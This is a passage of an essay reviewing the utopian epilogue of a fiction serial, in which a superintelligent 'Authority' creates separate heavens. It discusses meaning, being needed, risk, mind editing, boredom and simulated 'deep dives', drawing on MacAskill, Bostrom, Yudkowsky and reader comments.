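We don't have the Authority's endless land. Real resources are finite, as the LessWrong commenter who worried about people claiming galaxies pointed out. The same commenter thought status was zero-sum and imagined an odd trade in which someone who wants resources edits their own mind to become subservient to someone who wants status, in exchange for access to that person's resources. Another reader expected real heavens to be simulations, which would ease the shortage of land but leave some competition for space and for visits to the original Earth.

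In his list of fictional utopias, Karnofsky quotes a more cynical view from the blog Overcoming Bias, that people praise peace and prosperity but really crave fights in which they might rise above others. Separate heavens help somewhat, because one can have a best thief among its thousand thieves and another can have a best cook. They don't help someone who wants to be first among everybody, since only one person can be, and the applause of thespians won't satisfy anyone who cares whether the audience is real.

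A listener to the HPMOR Podcast proposed a heaven that would create new ways of earning admiration. Every wish would require a matching amount of effort, such as a thousand push-ups in a day for a car. In the hard version, tasks would be matched to results at random, and the matches would then stay fixed. If flying paper aeroplanes kept the place clean, the people who flew them would be heroes. It sounds fun for people who like that sort of thing, and Wales's scheme has room for it because nobody else would have to go.

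### Whether readers would call it utopia

The adapter called the epilogue a favourite depiction of utopia, though not necessarily a favourite outcome, mainly because it explores the drawbacks. Another reader agreed that there must be many utopias because people's preferences vary, and thought Wales had come as close as possible to satisfying people who want things from each other. A third found parts of it disconcerting but would be very happy with it because the likely alternative was annihilation.

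Others were less sure it deserved the name. One reader preferred the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, but still expected the next thirty years to turn out worse than Wales's heavens. Another objected to the assistants, arguing that most people who picture an ideal life imagine recognisable human experiences with far more happiness, and would find a world where everyone is lucky more natural than one where everyone has a genie.

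The most damaging doubt is that the low and middle heavens are only stops on the way to the high ones. One reader concluded this after noticing how fast most of the characters move upwards. If so, nearly everybody ends up in the high heavens, which the adaptation hardly shows. Mark is some evidence against this, but the story follows him for only one conversation. If his neighbours keep leaving for higher heavens, he could run short of real people again.

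### Leaving the design open

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) argued against choosing any final design for society. The essay, published by Forethought and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 January 2026, concerns the world after AI far surpasses the best humans in every field. He writes that people in every generation have felt sure they knew the perfect society, and that their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He expects the same of any utopia we might design now.

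He also thinks that fixing the most urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need a way to rank them. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society can find its way to a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. It would have material abundance and little risk of catastrophe, keep many options open, and help people think about their values. One commenter asked when aiming for viatopia would mean doing something different from solving problems one by one. That is a fair question, since abundance and safety appeal to almost everyone.

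The Authority follows part of this advice. It prescribes no way of life, creates new heavens as it learns what people want, and tells Mercen that it may change its mind if critics persuade it. But within a day it also decides who will rule, how births will work, and that nobody will be punished. Later generations can only petition for changes. MacAskill also wants a viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The people who set one up would still have to decide which of their convictions to protect from change.

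## What is left to live for when nothing is needed

Rance Su is weeding a field of milk leaves, the only crop he grows, when an avatar walks up and tells him that the world ended ten minutes ago. In the adaptation, he tests her by asking for a stack of gold, which appears on the road and comes up nearly to his hips. She says gold is worthless now. Milk leaves are worthless too, because anyone can have as many as they like by thinking of them. He is pleased when she cures a knee that has hurt for thirty years, but then he looks at his crop and feels that all the work he has ever done was for nothing.

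He is mostly wrong about this. People presumably bought and used his earlier harvests, and only the crop in front of him has lost its value. The avatar could have told him so, but instead she says that it's okay to be sad, and that he will have ways to deal with "unpleasant and unnecessary emotions" if they don't fade by themselves. She expects most people to spend their time making things, travelling, exploring, seeing friends, improving themselves or relaxing. If he would rather keep working, he can move to a low heaven where people still have to labour.

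Rance has still lost something, because nobody will need his next harvest. Some other characters want to be able to fail, and Bethel, the living house, can't decide who to be now that she could be anyone. These problems need different solutions, though people tend to call them all a loss of meaning. A farmer who gets his customers back may still have nothing to risk, and taking up a risky sport won't help Bethel decide who to be.

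### Being needed

In a low heaven, Rance's customers would go hungry without farmers, but only by choice, since any of them could leave for a place with free food. Clarabell's assistant explains well why this bothers people. They believe in getting as much done as efficiently as possible, and also in hard work. A farmer on the old Earth could act on both beliefs at once, but he has to choose between them now that a wish can fill a barn.

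The philosopher Nick Bostrom devotes *Deep Utopia* (2024) to this problem. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do practically everything better than people can. He worries less about the loss of paid work than about what he calls deep redundancy, in which leisure activities become pointless too. You have little reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into your head.

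Bostrom thinks pleasure, rich experience and activities enjoyed for their own sake would already make a life in which nothing is needed good. He thinks purpose could come partly from goals people set themselves, such as getting a golf ball into the hole without carrying it there, and partly from goals that depend on what other people want. For example, a machine can't do something for you if your friends care that you do it yourself.

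Valencia's family relies on goals like these. In *Epilogue 4*, her husband Jorge has learned woodworking instantly, on a whim. But the woodworking association he likes belongs to the middle heavens, and he may not bring a skill acquired that way to its meetings, so he is learning it again by hand. When their daughter Amy eats the ripe blueberries needed for a pie, Valencia makes up the ingredients for a duplication spell (a yew wand, some chalk and a sprig of chamomile) to give herself an excuse to go into the woods.

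In the anonymous scene about the party's trip, Juniper opens jars for Amaryllis, who pretends she can't. When a friend asks whether the jars really open only for him, Juniper admits that she is pretending and asks the friend not to dissect it. The kiss he gets afterwards is real, so he loses nothing by knowing. The pretence would matter much more to someone who became a doctor to save lives and whose patients were only pretending to be ill.

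One LessWrong reader thought the only thing utopias lack is sentient beings to help, and suggested thespians, other pleasures, or removing the wish to help as remedies. These might make people feel better, but none of them produces a person who would be worse off without you. I don't think the epilogue has an answer for someone who wants to be needed in that way.

### The freedom to fail

Wales does better with people who want a challenge. In *Epilogue 6*, "The Narrator, the Angel, and the Devil", two versions of Fenn, one of Juniper's old companions, live with a copy of Juniper called the Narrator. Fenn's son Nellan, raised by other people, visits to say that he has got into a barrisball league and will be away for six months. Barrisball has a hundred teams of a hundred players, each player with a special power, and rules that grow more complicated over time. The organisers considered adding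 thespian teams so that everyone could be better than somebody, but decided against it. The Fenns are frightened that Nellan could finish in the bottom tier.

This is a decent answer to the LessWrong reader who thought that a stake doesn't count if you can take it back. Nellan can presumably leave the league, but leaving won't improve his record, and a losing team can't undo a loss by withdrawing its consent. The organisers did reduce the risk, though, by turning away people they expected to have a bad time.

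The Fenns took a bigger risk when they first wrote to him. Anyone in the heavens can secretly shut out anyone else, so the Fenns didn't know whether he would see the letter. He replied the same day. If he hadn't, the Authority could have taken away their hurt, with their permission, but it couldn't have made him want to know them. He calls them "mom" on his way out, and this matters because he was free not to.

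The complaint still holds for physical danger. A climber who can stop a fall halfway down isn't risking their life, however frightened they feel.

### Bethel's empty house

In "Multitudes", *Epilogue 7*, Bethel ought to find it easier than most to edit her mind. Her mind is made of pieces with names and histories, such as Loyal Recurve and the Diadem of Focused Intent, and she was used to adding and removing them long before the heavens existed. The Narrator's Fenns like to sleep with thespians, so he cut out his jealousy without much thought. But he had one troublesome feeling that he wanted to lose, while Bethel is considering every piece at once, including whichever ones she would use to decide.

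Her assistant can describe the options but won't choose for her unless she tells it to do as it pleases, and she realises that this would be a choice too. She asks Valencia whether there is a solution. Valencia doubts it, because people who keep having new experiences must keep deciding who they are.

Bethel, who is a house, works on her rooms. For much of a year she stands empty, studies architecture and has thespians try out the beds. Houses used to take their shape from the local weather, materials and customs. Bethel's shape doesn't have to, so she invents quarries that might have supplied the stone and guilds that might have trained the builders.

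Eventually she writes to a different Juniper, who had his own adventures in another world and doesn't know her. He tells her she must find a purpose before she can decide what kind of home to be. He also says of the heavens that "if we're miserable in them, it's our own fault." His view is understandable, since nobody has hunger or illness to blame any more and anyone can get help by asking.

But people may need help with the very thing that stops them from asking for it. Bethel suspects she keeps the assistant out of her mind because it would succeed in removing her pain and hesitation. She has reason to value the hesitation, which she learned after seriously harming the original Juniper. Not all misery in the heavens is self-inflicted, either. Raven loved a man who never loved her back. "Fault" is also an odd word in a world whose ruler thinks nobody deserves punishment.

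This Juniper offers Bethel sex, and then twenty-four hours in which she may torture him. He would really suffer, and an assistant could confirm it. He explains that there is little real good left to do in the heavens and that this might help someone. "Perhaps another time," she says. This is evidently the chapter that the adapter left out because it reveals little about utopia. That seems a strange judgement, since Juniper is offering to let someone skin him because he has run out of ways to be useful.

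After he leaves, Bethel finally lets the assistant read her mind. It names itself Winsome, suggests some societies she might join, and says it has tenants in mind who, like her, have trouble allowing themselves to be happy. Bethel asks about them and begins to build a new home. She still hasn't settled who she is, but she has people to prepare it for. A suspicious reader may object that a Juniper has talked her into confiding in a mind grown from Juniper, and Bethel says much the same to him herself.

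### Whether to edit out boredom

The party's trip nearly turns into an argument between "traditionalists" and "modifiers", and Fenn begs the others not to talk politics. Valencia likes sneezing and having her body interrupt what she is doing. Amaryllis, who no longer blinks, asks why people who enjoy bodily functions don't turn up the pleasure, and answers that they are just attached to the way things are.

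Valencia is less attached to human limits, and she and Amaryllis each keep the ones they like. In *Epilogue 4*, Valencia tries to cook with the seasons but gives up in winter, when preserved vegetables get dull. She keeps some limits because they help her appreciate the world, but she says she wouldn't let a rock hit her child just to have the joy of comforting them. Amaryllis wants to carry her baby for the full nine months, but without pain in childbirth.

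Raven, who lived through the Second Empire, has a more serious objection. She is uncomfortable with people having so much power over their own minds, even with safeguards. Consent doesn't fully resolve her objection, because a person will usually approve of an edit afterwards, possibly because of the edit itself.

Boredom is a particularly awkward problem. On the first morning in heaven, Amaryllis arranges for every bite of bacon to be as good as the first. Later, Juniper's friend Grak predicts that within twenty years people will be chasing weirdness for its own sake. Juniper replies that they can remove their need for novelty. This would be a much bigger change, because Amaryllis can enjoy bacon for ever and still want to do other things, while a person with no need for novelty might never move on from one activity to another.

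Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in *Serious Stories* (2009), one of his essays on fun theory, the study of what would make a very good future worth living in. He guessed that we could make each roast goose as delightful as the last without anyone starving first for the contrast. But he considered boredom as indispensable as sympathy, and wanted people to keep looking for something better.

### Good stories and good lives

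LessWrong's page on *fun theory* quotes George Orwell's observation that the usual Christian heaven "would attract nobody". In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky connects this problem to the advice writers get that stories need conflict and pain. He finds reading about characters for whom everything goes right as grating as a fingernail on a blackboard, and he asks whether living that way would feel the same. He thinks we judge stories and lives by different standards, since most of us don't feel our lives are worse for having no assassins to dodge. He also suggests that a story may need only striving, and that somebody might test this.

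Wales comes close to testing it with Godsgame, which the Junipers invented and play in *Epilogue 6*. The players are rival gods over a single miniature world. Each has three secret themes and a limited supply of godly power to spend on things like religions and magic systems, and tries to steer the world towards stories that fit those themes. A game usually covers five thousand years, and the best stories from the world decide how well each player has done. The Narrator loses more often than he wins and has refused a handicap, but he enjoys himself anyway. His main theme is Ruin, and he can devastate civilisations without anyone suffering because thespians play all the inhabitants, whereas the Dungeon Master played much the same game with people who could feel it.

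But most of the strong feeling in the epilogue comes from troubles that began on Aerb, such as Bethel's guilt, the Fenns' lost years with Nellan, and Raven's love for Uther. Valencia's other daughter, who is four and too young to remember Aerb clearly, asks why people used to want to be hurt, because she can't imagine anyone getting hurt without wanting it. Yudkowsky wondered whether *Romeo and Juliet* would still mean anything to children who grew up without our worst evils, and whether they would go on to abolish heartbreak too.

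Yudkowsky favoured what he called the path of courage, a world that still has broken legs and broken hearts "but no broken people". He admitted he might prefer it only because it was the smaller change. In most of Wales's heavens, people feel no physical pain unless they ask to, and they can also have heartbreak removed, so anyone who wants Yudkowsky's path has to choose it.

In the next essay, *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a good future would frighten us for the same reason our own time would frighten Benjamin Franklin. Franklin might agree that life had improved and still find parts of it disgusting. So Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would be out of place, adding any arguably good idea that offended him. He got rid of science textbooks, for instance, because they spoil the fun of discovery. He added that an idea isn't right just because it shocks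 people.

Wales follows this up to a point. Mark and Mercen are miserable in a world that has done them no physical harm, and the two Fenns share one body to greet Nellan, each steering from an imaginary cockpit. But the Authority reduces the shock by giving people avatars and heavens to suit them, so anyone who dislikes the new ways can mostly avoid them. Yudkowsky describes the futures he used to propose as having "everything voluntary, with clearly lighted exit signs", which fairly describes Wales's heavens. Yudkowsky had begun to suspect that such futures appeal to people who live in constant danger, and would suit them less once the fear was gone.

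### Forgetting that one is in heaven

The last chapter of the adaptation introduces deep dives, in which people enter a simulated life and forget the heavens until they come out. During a dive, their losses seem final and other people seem to need them. They also can't take back what they have staked, because they don't know there is anyone to ask.

One LessWrong reader was disturbed to find frequent deep dives the most attractive idea in the story. The reader saw them as an admission that utopia can't be enough without editing minds or memories, because merely knowing that you live in one takes away the meaning. The reader also expected dives to be popular in the way that films, books and video games are. That comparison partly answers the worry, since people who go to the cinema aren't admitting that their lives are empty. But unlike people in a deep dive, they remember choosing the fiction.

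Valencia and Nellan make a better reply. Valencia knows that nothing terrible can happen, and she still thinks carefully about when to pick her cucumbers. So knowing that they live in a utopia doesn't make life meaningless for everyone. But the objection is right about people who need to believe that they could lose everything, and the Authority can satisfy them only by helping them forget that they live in a utopia.

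Deep dives also fit awkwardly with the Authority's rules. It refused to put people in private worlds full of actors without telling them, and a dive is close to that, except that the person agrees in advance. But someone who loses a child inside the dive doesn't remember agreeing and doesn't know how to stop. Ulysses also agreed in advance when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, but he remembered giving the order.

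### The trillionth year

The reader who worried about deep dives also pointed out that the story covers less than one human lifetime after the takeover. In this reader's view, the real difficulty is making your trillionth year worthwhile, and *Friendship Is Optimal* came closest to showing how, though it didn't give a full picture. Another reader imagined having an orgy with a hundred thespians, getting bored, modifying their own brain to learn everything there is to learn, and getting more bored. They would then speed up time to wait for something to happen, but nothing ever would.

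Wales's characters could try a deep dive, which might make a sunrise seem new, though the old memories would presumably return afterwards. Removing boredom would work, but in *Serious Stories* Yudkowsky feared that removing enough of human nature would leave only a simple pleasure-seeker. Other people seem the best hope, because they change too and keep inventing things like barrisball. Nobody has to want the trillionth year in advance, as long as they want the next one. But none of this shows what such a life would be like, and the objection stands.

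I can't find any answer to the complaint about the high heavens. The student Sutsu Su drops out of the story as soon as she reaches them. The closest the story comes to showing them at length is Valencia's home in the "Mid-Uppers", where she lives almost without enhancements because she likes the neighbourhood. Readers therefore have no way to judge the place where the Authority expects most people to be happiest, though an author can hardly be blamed for not writing minds far beyond his own.
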